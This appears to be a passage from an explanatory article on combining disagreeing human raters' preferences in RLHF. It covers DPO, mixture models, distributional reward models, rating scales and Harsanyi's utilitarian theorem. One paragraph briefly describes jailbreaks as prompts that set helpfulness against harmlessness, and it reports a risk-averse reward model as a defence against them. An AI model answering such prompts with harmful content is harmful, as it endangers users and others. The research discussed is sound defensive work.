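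We can represent the 70–30 example with ten types, seven that gain 1 unit from A and three that lose 4. Their differences add up to −5, so unanimous votes for B are about 148 times as common as unanimous votes for A, which gives the correct mean of −0.5. But the method leaves almost all the votes unused, because only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous. A unanimous vote for B requires all seven types who prefer A to vote for B by mistake.

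The paper proves that with more than three types, any loss that compares responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model must ignore disagreements to find the best policy with unlimited data. A direct method therefore can't be both consistent and data-efficient.

Alternatively, the developer can train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, and relabel the comparisons with those averages before running DPO. This also uses the disagreements, but the developer has to train and store several models.

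In the paper's largest experiment, the researchers tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's public comparisons with artificial labels. One type of simulated rater liked long responses, another short ones, and the third medium ones. The table gives the share of test pairs that each method put in the order of average utility:

| | Anonymous votes | Unanimous votes |
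|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The improvement of 4.3 percentage points does not account for the method needing far more votes than the standard one. For each pair, the researchers drew new votes from the three simulated types until all three agreed. Real raters would have to judge the same pair repeatedly, and their answers might not vary independently as the simulated ones did.

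### Sorting raters into groups

Developers often don't know what types of rater they have. A *mixture model* tries to work this out from the votes by assuming that raters belong to a small number of groups and that each group has its own scores. The usual way to fit one is an algorithm called expectation–maximisation:

1. Start with a guess at each group's size and scores.
2. Use each rater's votes to calculate the probability that the rater belongs to each group.
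3. Refit the sizes and scores with those probabilities as weights, and return to step 2 until the results settle.

One vote per rater isn't enough to identify the rater's group reliably. In the 70–30 example at β = 1, someone who votes for B has a 61% chance of belonging to the minority. If the same person chooses B in five similar comparisons, the probability rises above 99%. Once raters can be sorted into groups, the majority's 73% support for A implies a score difference of +1, and the minority's 2% support implies −4. The average weighted by group size is −0.5.

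*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* discusses EM-DPO, which learns the groups and a policy for each at the same time, but notes that it adds complexity and isn't guaranteed to succeed. Identifying the groups also requires extra assumptions. Using the wrong number of groups can cancel the benefit, as it did in the earlier experiment with simulated personas.

Even a perfect grouping of raters can give the wrong average, because the score difference within a group is its utility difference multiplied by β, the sharpness of the group's choices. If the minority's choices were a tenth as sharp as the majority's, their measured difference would be −0.4 instead of −4, and the weighted average would be +0.58. Grouping identifies who disagrees, but the groups' utilities are comparable only if every group's choices are equally sharp.

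None of these methods works if raters always choose the response they prefer, because repeated votes then show which 30 people dislike A but not whether they lose 1 unit or 4.

### A spread of scores instead of one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which changes the reward model instead of the data. The model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context, such as the customers' income in the college admissions example, affects how people judge that response.

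Ordinary comparisons contain some information about the spread, because a divisive response wins close to half the time against very different opponents. In the earlier example of symmetric disagreement, half the raters loved A and half disliked it, so A won only 50.4% of comparisons against B and 57.0% against the much worse C. Standard training therefore put B first, although A had the highest average.

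Suppose instead that each response has a bell curve of scores, and that a comparison draws one score from each curve and picks the higher. If we set the means of B and C to their true values, 2 and 0, and give them the same spread, an exact fit to the win rates gives A a mean of 2.11 and a standard deviation of 11.9, compared with a standard deviation of 1.2 for B and C. The means now put the responses in the right order, and A's large spread shows that it is divisive.

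This success depends on the shape of the curves. Bell curves are symmetric, so the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the votes. In the 70–30 example at β = 1, the model would still put A first. Distributional learning doesn't recover the average when the disagreement is skewed, unless the developer already knows the right shape.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels they used for standard training. The distributional models did not receive the criterion behind each label, but they showed greater uncertainty about responses on which the two objectives conflicted. The researchers also measured the effect of the missing information with *r²*, the share of the variation in scores that the known features of a response explain.

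They then made the model risk-averse, so that a response with a wide spread got a lower score. Many *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot, work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, so their harmful answers tend to have wide spreads. With standard training on the mixed labels, the reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that risk aversion dramatically reduced this rate. These results are from 2023, using models of that time, and concern the reward model's preferences, not the answers of a chatbot tuned with it.

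Risk aversion is a different aim from maximising average utility. In the example above, subtracting 2% of each response's standard deviation from its mean puts B ahead of A again. A response can also have a wide spread because it greatly helps a minority. In the college admissions example, a risk-averse model might score information on grants even lower.

### Ratings and strength labels

Ratings measure the size of a preference most directly. If a model is trained to predict raters' utilities by minimising the average squared error, its best prediction is the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds even when information about the raters is missing. Minimising the average absolute error would give the median instead.

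The result applies to utilities, but raters give numbers on a scale. Some raters are more lenient than others, and some use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. A rating combines the person's opinion of the response with these habits.

Leniency does little harm if the same person rates both responses. Someone who adds 2 points to every rating doesn't change the difference between the two. If different people rate the two responses, one may look better only because its raters were more lenient.

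Differences in the range that people use are harder to correct. A gap of 4 points from one rater may mean the same as a gap of 1 from another, or the first rater may care more. Researchers sometimes standardise ratings by dividing each person's scores by that person's spread. If each rater scores just two responses, this makes every preference the same size and brings back majority voting. With more responses, it keeps some information about the relative strength of each person's preferences, but removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

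Subtracting one rating from another can help for a different reason too. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare two ways to learn from numerical rewards. A *pointwise* loss fits the reward of each response separately. Their *pairwise* loss fits the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt:

loss = average of [(r(A) − r(B)) − (reward of A − reward of B)]²

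This loss keeps the size of each difference, so the best fit for a single pair is the mean difference. Training is pushed towards the median when the developer reduces each pair to "chosen" and "rejected", not by the use of pairs itself.

The pairwise loss cancels any shift that adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, as when some prompts get high scores for all their responses. A pointwise model that can't represent these shifts may learn the wrong order of responses. But taking differences also discards information, and Lee and colleagues show that this can make the estimates noisier when the shifts are small and few pairs contain a useful contrast. For the linear models they study, neither method is always better.

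They tested both on 1,000 prompts, with up to 512 scored responses for each training prompt. They measured *regret*, the amount by which the reward of the selected response falls short of the best available. With at least 64 responses per prompt, the pairwise loss had clearly lower regret for all three sources of rewards. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

Existing reward models produced all the scores in this experiment, so the results don't show how well the methods handle human ratings. The shifts also varied by prompt rather than by rater. The same subtraction would remove a rater's leniency if that person scored both responses, but it wouldn't correct for raters who use a wider or narrower range of scores.

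A *strength label* records the size of a preference without separate ratings, for example by letting a rater mark one response as "slightly better" or "much better". The developer has to turn these words into numbers and decide how to use them in the loss. Some common choices don't recover the average. In the 70–30 example, suppose that raters choose reliably and label their preferences accurately, with 1 for the majority and 4 for the minority:

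| Use of the label | Fitted lead of A over B |
|---|---|
| Ignored | +0.85 |
| Subtracted from the score gap in the logistic loss | +1.30 |
| Multiplied by the logistic loss of each vote | −0.54 |
| Treated as the difference to fit with squared error | −0.50 |

The second row uses a *margin*, which trains the reward model to score the chosen response above the other by at least roughly the size of the label. Lee and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a reward model with a margin-adjusted Bradley–Terry loss on pairs built from GPT-4's ratings. In the second row, the margin increases the error because the logistic loss limits each vote's influence on the scores. The minority's votes are already close to that limit, so a larger margin adds little to their influence but increases the majority's.

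Weighting each comparison by its label gives strong preferences more influence. For a single pair, the reward model then ranks B, the minority's choice, first when the minority's total loss from A exceeds the majority's total gain, which is also when B has the higher mean value. Fitting the labeled differences with squared error also recovers the size of the mean difference.

All these figures assume accurate labels. A scale that stops at "much better" can't distinguish a serious loss from a catastrophic one. Ratings may also be less consistent than simple choices, and asking for ratings or preference strengths adds to the rater's work. A developer could limit the extra work by asking for strengths on only some pairs, then checking how often they reverse the majority's order.

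The table lists the assumptions for each kind of data. Every kind also requires the assumption that a unit of utility means the same thing for different people.

| Data | Main assumption | What becomes identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous votes | Symmetric disagreement | Order of average utilities |
| Votes with response times | Drift-diffusion model with one boundary for all raters and a fixed reading time | Mean utility difference |
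| Two comparisons per rater | Bradley–Terry choices with equal sharpness and moderate disagreement | Approximate variance, and a closer estimate of the mean if skew is small |
| One vote from every type of rater | Known, equally common types with Bradley–Terry choices of equal sharpness | Mean utility difference |
| Many comparisons per rater | A few groups with similar members and equal sharpness | Each group's size and utility differences, and therefore the mean |
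| Anonymous votes with a distributional reward model | Correct shape for the distribution of scores | Spread of scores, and the order of the averages |
| Separate ratings of each response | All raters use the scale in the same way | Average utility |
| Ratings of both responses by the same person | Raters may differ in leniency but not in the size of a point | Mean utility difference |
| Strength labels | Each label means the same utility difference for everyone | Mean utility difference |

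## Whether average utility is the right target

Collecting response times, repeated votes or ratings makes sense only if a developer should try to maximize average utility. The best-known argument for that goal is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A policy that draws its responses at random is a lottery in this sense. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

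1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, which takes everyone into account, obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms require a complete and consistent ranking of lotteries without sudden jumps. They also require that replacing part of a lottery with something equally good leaves the whole lottery equally good. In a note to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi calls this last requirement decisive for measuring utility on a scale rather than just ranking outcomes. Anyone who obeys the axioms ranks lotteries as if each outcome had a number, its *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility*, and lotteries with higher expected numbers were better.

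The conclusion is that the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of people's utilities. Mongin (1994) writes it as

u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b

where uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ is that person's weight. With two people, the reasoning goes like this:

- By premise 1, only a person's expected utility matters to that person, so two numbers describe any lottery, such as (3, 5).
- By premise 3, two lotteries with the same pair of numbers are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on the pair.
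- Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives a pair halfway between theirs. By premise 2, the overall value is then halfway between theirs too. A function that always behaves this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

Following the majority can violate the third premise. Suppose ten people ask a chatbot ten kinds of question. On each kind, seven of them gain 1 unit from answer A instead of B and three lose 4, with the minority varying so that each person is in it three times. A policy that always gives the majority's answer then leaves every person worse off by 5 units over the ten questions than one that always answers B, since 7 × 1 − 3 × 4 = −5. This conclusion doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's.

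If the same three people lose every time, the premises alone don't settle the matter. For such cases, Harsanyi had a second argument, in which he considered what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being any member of the group, with that member's tastes. In the 70–30 example, A would give this person a 70% chance of gaining 1 and a 30% chance of losing 4, so they would refuse it. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his conclusion that social welfare is the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society". The philosopher John Rawls imagined a similar choice but thought people would guard against the worst position.

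Aouad and colleagues cite the theorem to justify aiming for the average, and they also argue directly from the case of a strongly affected minority. It seems wrong for 70% of people with a negligible preference to override 30% with a strong one. The case is persuasive, but it assumes that the strength of each preference is known, and a developer would have to find that out.

### Doubts about the premises

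If two people equally need a single dose of medicine, giving it to either is equally good, so by premise 2 tossing a coin for it is no better. Many people think the toss is better because it is fair. Greaves cites Peter Diamond among those who doubt that an overall ranking has to obey the axioms. A defender of the premise can answer that a fair chance has value, so getting the medicine after a toss is a different outcome from getting it without one. This preserves the premise, but utilities must then account for how the decision was made, which a vote on two finished responses can't show.

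Premise 3 conflicts with caring about equality for its own sake. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two people 10 units of utility and the other nothing. Each person expects 5 units on average, so both prefer the toss to receiving 4.9 for certain. The toss is therefore better under premise 3, even though it always leaves one person with nothing. The reply is that forbidding the toss would overrule a choice both people would make.

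People may also agree on a lottery only because they are all mistaken about the facts. Harsanyi's 1955 paper allows for this by suggesting that actual preferences could be replaced by those a person would have with perfect information, logic and care. A rater who skims two long answers may fall well short of these conditions.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The three premises, if accepted, support only a weighted sum of the raters' utilities, while an average also requires a common unit across raters. In the 70–30 example, A has the higher sum if a unit for each minority rater counts for less than 7/12, or about 58%, of a unit for each majority rater.

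A person's choices between lotteries provide a unit for measuring that person's utility. If someone prefers a middling outcome to an even chance of the best or the worst, they gain more utility in going from the worst to the middling outcome than from the middling to the best. But these choices don't show how one person's gains compare with another's. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) names the economist Lionel Robbins as a very influential opponent of such comparisons. The sceptics' main argument is that we can observe our own satisfaction but have only indirect evidence of anyone else's.

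Harsanyi replies that we make these comparisons all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. People's tastes differ for reasons such as genes, education and experience, so in principle a single function could give anyone's utility from their circumstances and these factors. Nobody knows the function well, and estimates will sometimes be wrong, especially across cultures, but such errors don't make the comparisons meaningless. He admits that an outsider may have no way to tell whether the admirers of an obscure form of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

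Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends comparing utility between people. It uses the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. This increase can serve as a common unit of utility, provided that it is worth the same to everyone.

A developer may not need to compare different people's gains and losses exactly. In the 70–30 example, B still has the higher average utility unless the estimate overstates the minority's losses relative to the majority's gains by a factor of more than 1.7. Even without a precise unit, anyone can see that information about a college grant can matter more to a student who needs it than a slightly shorter answer matters to one who doesn't.

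### Utilities from votes and utilities from lotteries

A reward model instead infers utilities from how often raters choose one response over another. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities concern fixed outcomes, while the theorem concerns lotteries. The two kinds of utility can differ even for one person. With β at 1, a rater who chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, has utilities of about 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. But if the same rater is cautious, they might give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C only if the chance of A were at least 80%. On a lottery scale with A at 2 and C at 0, B is then worth 1.6.

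Suppose half the raters are like this, and for the other half A is worse than B by 0.8 units on both scales. A's mean utility minus B's is (1 − 0.8)/2 = +0.1 with utilities from votes and (0.4 − 0.8)/2 = −0.2 with utilities from lotteries, so A has the higher average in the first case and B in the second. A developer could ask raters to choose between lotteries, but ordinary preference data contain no such choices.

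The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also question whether even utilities derived from lotteries measure well-being. For instance, a person's well-being might be the square root of their lottery utility. The ranking of fixed outcomes would be the same, but the sum of people's utilities would no longer be the sum of their well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" probably had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to adopt the lottery scale, and the dispute is about words. This reply is a better defense of the theorem than of reward models, because we can't assume without evidence that utilities inferred from votes match either scale.

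### The case for the majority

Majority voting doesn't need a common unit of utility, because it counts only which response each rater prefers. When there is just one pair to decide, it also gives raters no reason to exaggerate. Suppose 70 raters value A 1 unit more than B, and 30 value it 1 unit less. Honest ratings give A an average lead of 0.4. If the 30 claim to value A 4 units less, the average becomes −0.5 and B wins. In a majority vote, exaggerating doesn't give the 30 any extra weight, so A still wins 70 to 30.

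Limiting the rating scale doesn't solve this. If every rater exaggerates as far as the scale allows, all the reported differences are the same size, and the average gives the same result as a majority vote.

Raters who exaggerate can do great damage in more complex methods. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses one such method, Pessimistic Social Welfare. In its example, a single rater who disagrees with all the others overstates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody, and the resulting policy can be almost arbitrarily bad.

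Voting loses this advantage once there is a third response, because raters can then gain by misreporting which of two responses they prefer, as in the earlier 60/40 example. The advantage may also matter little in practice, since contractors who will never use the product have no obvious reason to exaggerate.

The main problem with majority voting is that small gains to many people can outweigh grave harm to a few. This can happen with averaging too. If 99 raters gain 1 unit each and one loses 50, the mean change is +0.49. But the mean change becomes negative once that one person's loss exceeds 99 units, while the majority still favors the change however large the loss is.

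### Christiano's defence of comparisons

In the Arbital text on optimising with comparisons, Christiano considers whether it is acceptable to discard the strength of preferences. Like Nash learning, he treats comparisons as a game between two players who each pick an option, and he looks at the equilibrium. His argument has three steps:

1. If preferences come as comparisons, which may form cycles, the equilibrium is the only solution that could be sensible.
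2. No option reliably beats one that the equilibrium selects. For any rival, there is some plausible third option against which the selected one does better than the rival.
3. For most of the uses he has in mind, this is good enough, even if each comparison records only which option is better.

The earlier cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, shows how much the second step leaves open. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium has to be a mixture when there is no majority winner, and here it picks each response a third of the time. B is included because it beats C, which beats A. The mixture's average utility is only 1.89, compared with 3.67 for A and 1 for B.

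In the 70–30 example, the equilibrium is always A, however much the minority loses. Christiano doesn't claim otherwise, and he adds that being the only candidate doesn't make the equilibrium sensible. He also describes the problem as one reviewer comparing a system's possible actions. That reviewer can consider readers with allergies when deciding whether a recipe needs its warning. If all raters vote with only themselves in mind, the majority ignores those readers.

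### Making everyone better off

One way to avoid choosing between the average and the majority is to accept only changes that harm nobody. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, start from an existing policy and each rater's ranking of sample outputs. They look for a new policy whose expected utility is at least as high for every rater, under every set of utilities that fits that rater's ranking. To satisfy this condition, called *stochastic dominance*, the method moves probability from one output to another only if no rater ranks the second lower.

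Any measure of social welfare that never falls when someone gains will then be at least as high under the new policy as under the old one. In effect, this argument uses only the third of Harsanyi's three premises.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that moves to a target. Two artificial raters preferred short paths, and one also preferred paths that avoided certain grey regions. The table gives the improvement over the original policy in standard deviations of its reward. The combined reward has its own standard deviation, so the last column isn't an average of the other two.

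| Method | First rater | Second rater | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | +0.620 | +0.438 | +1.090 |
| Self-play on comparisons | +1.800 | −0.223 | +1.772 |
| Training on the true rewards | +0.843 | −0.404 | +0.549 |

Only stochastic dominance helped both raters, but its combined gain was 38% smaller than self-play's. The third method had the smallest combined gain even though it had access to the true rewards, so the results depend partly on how well each algorithm worked, not just on its objective.

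Two raters agree fairly often, but with many raters, one dissenter can block a change that greatly benefits everyone else, and so can one mistaken vote. If 100 raters all prefer the same response but each clicks the wrong one 1% of the time, their votes are unanimous only 37% of the time. The method also favours the status quo. In the 70–30 example it can't change the policy at all, so the result depends entirely on the starting policy.

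### Protecting the worst-off

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, is designed to maximize the utility of whoever is worst off. The rescaled 70–30 example shows how this differs from the other targets. A is worth 0.25 to the majority and 0 to the minority, while B is worth 0 to the majority and 1 to the minority. The reference model produces A and B equally often.

| Target | Share of A | Utility for the 70 | Utility for the 30 | Average utility |
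|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Majority preference | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.175 |
| No one worse off than before | 50% | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.2375 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Maximising the average leaves 70 of the 100 raters with nothing, which is a fair objection to it. Prioritising the worst-off instead makes the two groups equal, but lowers the average by a third from its maximum. In other cases the loss can be arbitrarily large, because any gain to the worst-off, however small, outweighs any loss to people who remain better off than they are.

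As Harsanyi points out, averaging requires utility differences to be comparable between people, while protecting the worst-off requires utility levels to be comparable. Suppose both responses are worth 0.75 more to the majority than in the table. The difference between A and B stays the same for each group, so B still has the highest average. But the policy that does best for the worst-off now answers A 20% of the time instead of 80%.

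A group can gain by misreporting its utilities here too, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that MaxMin-RLHF is vulnerable to this. If the majority in the table reported its utilities as half their real values, the policy would answer A 89% of the time. The majority's real utility would rise from 0.2 to 0.22, and the minority's would fall from 0.2 to 0.11.

### What the ratings are for

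The right target also depends on why a developer consults raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide *evidence* about a fact or about what a community believes and prefers. Or they may have *authority* to decide, as representatives of the wider population.

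Under extension, the raters' own utilities don't matter. Coyne's example is the InstructGPT work. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them. Disagreement then counts as noise, so a majority label is usually enough, and the designers can overrule it.

If raters are estimating a fact, there is also no general reason to prefer the average. Suppose five people estimate the right dose of a drug in milligrams as 4, 5, 5, 6 and 100. The median is 5 and the average is 24, and the median is the better guide because the outlier has little effect on it. When errors follow a bell curve, the average is more precise, and the median needs about 57% more raters to match it. The choice depends on how the raters' errors are distributed, not on whose interests count.

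Majority votes on facts have a separate justification, *Condorcet's jury theorem*. If raters are independent and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if an error is so well hidden that each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right 2% of the time. For such questions, Coyne recommends choosing raters for their expertise.

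Now suppose the same five numbers measure the harm that a response would do to five different people. The 100 is then the most important number in the list rather than a likely mistake, but the median would stay at 5 even if the 100 were 1,000. When raters report their own stakes, taking the median discards the size of the largest stakes, which is the information that matters most.

When votes are used as evidence of a community's preferences, Coyne recommends keeping a measure such as the percentage who chose each response, rather than only the majority label. That percentage gives the size of the minority but not how much its members lose if the majority's choice is adopted, so a developer who wants the average also needs information about those losses.

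The best defence of majority rule is its authority, since people often accept a vote they lost, especially if they expect to win others. Coyne calls majority rule the default way of settling disagreements, though he thinks the choice needs further moral argument. Voting is fairer when people take turns in the minority, but the outcome can still be bad. In the earlier example, all ten people took turns and all ended up worse off. A group that is always in the minority has an even stronger complaint.

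Coyne uses the term *majoritarian collapse* for failing to consider minority preferences when it is ethically important to do so. He suggests that it can happen when developers treat raters' dissent as noise, although the raters should count as representatives or as evidence of what people want. He would match the raters' role to the question: extension for tone, evidence of fact for a medication dose, evidence of preferences for offensiveness, and authority for whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. Each would need its own way of choosing and instructing raters and combining their judgments. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how to weigh the results against each other.

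Current data often mix raters' own needs with their judgments about what other people need. Coyne points out that an instruction to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't tell raters whose standard to apply. If 30 of 100 raters object to a recipe without its allergy warning, they may need the warning themselves, or they may think that other readers need it, which the other 70 raters dispute.
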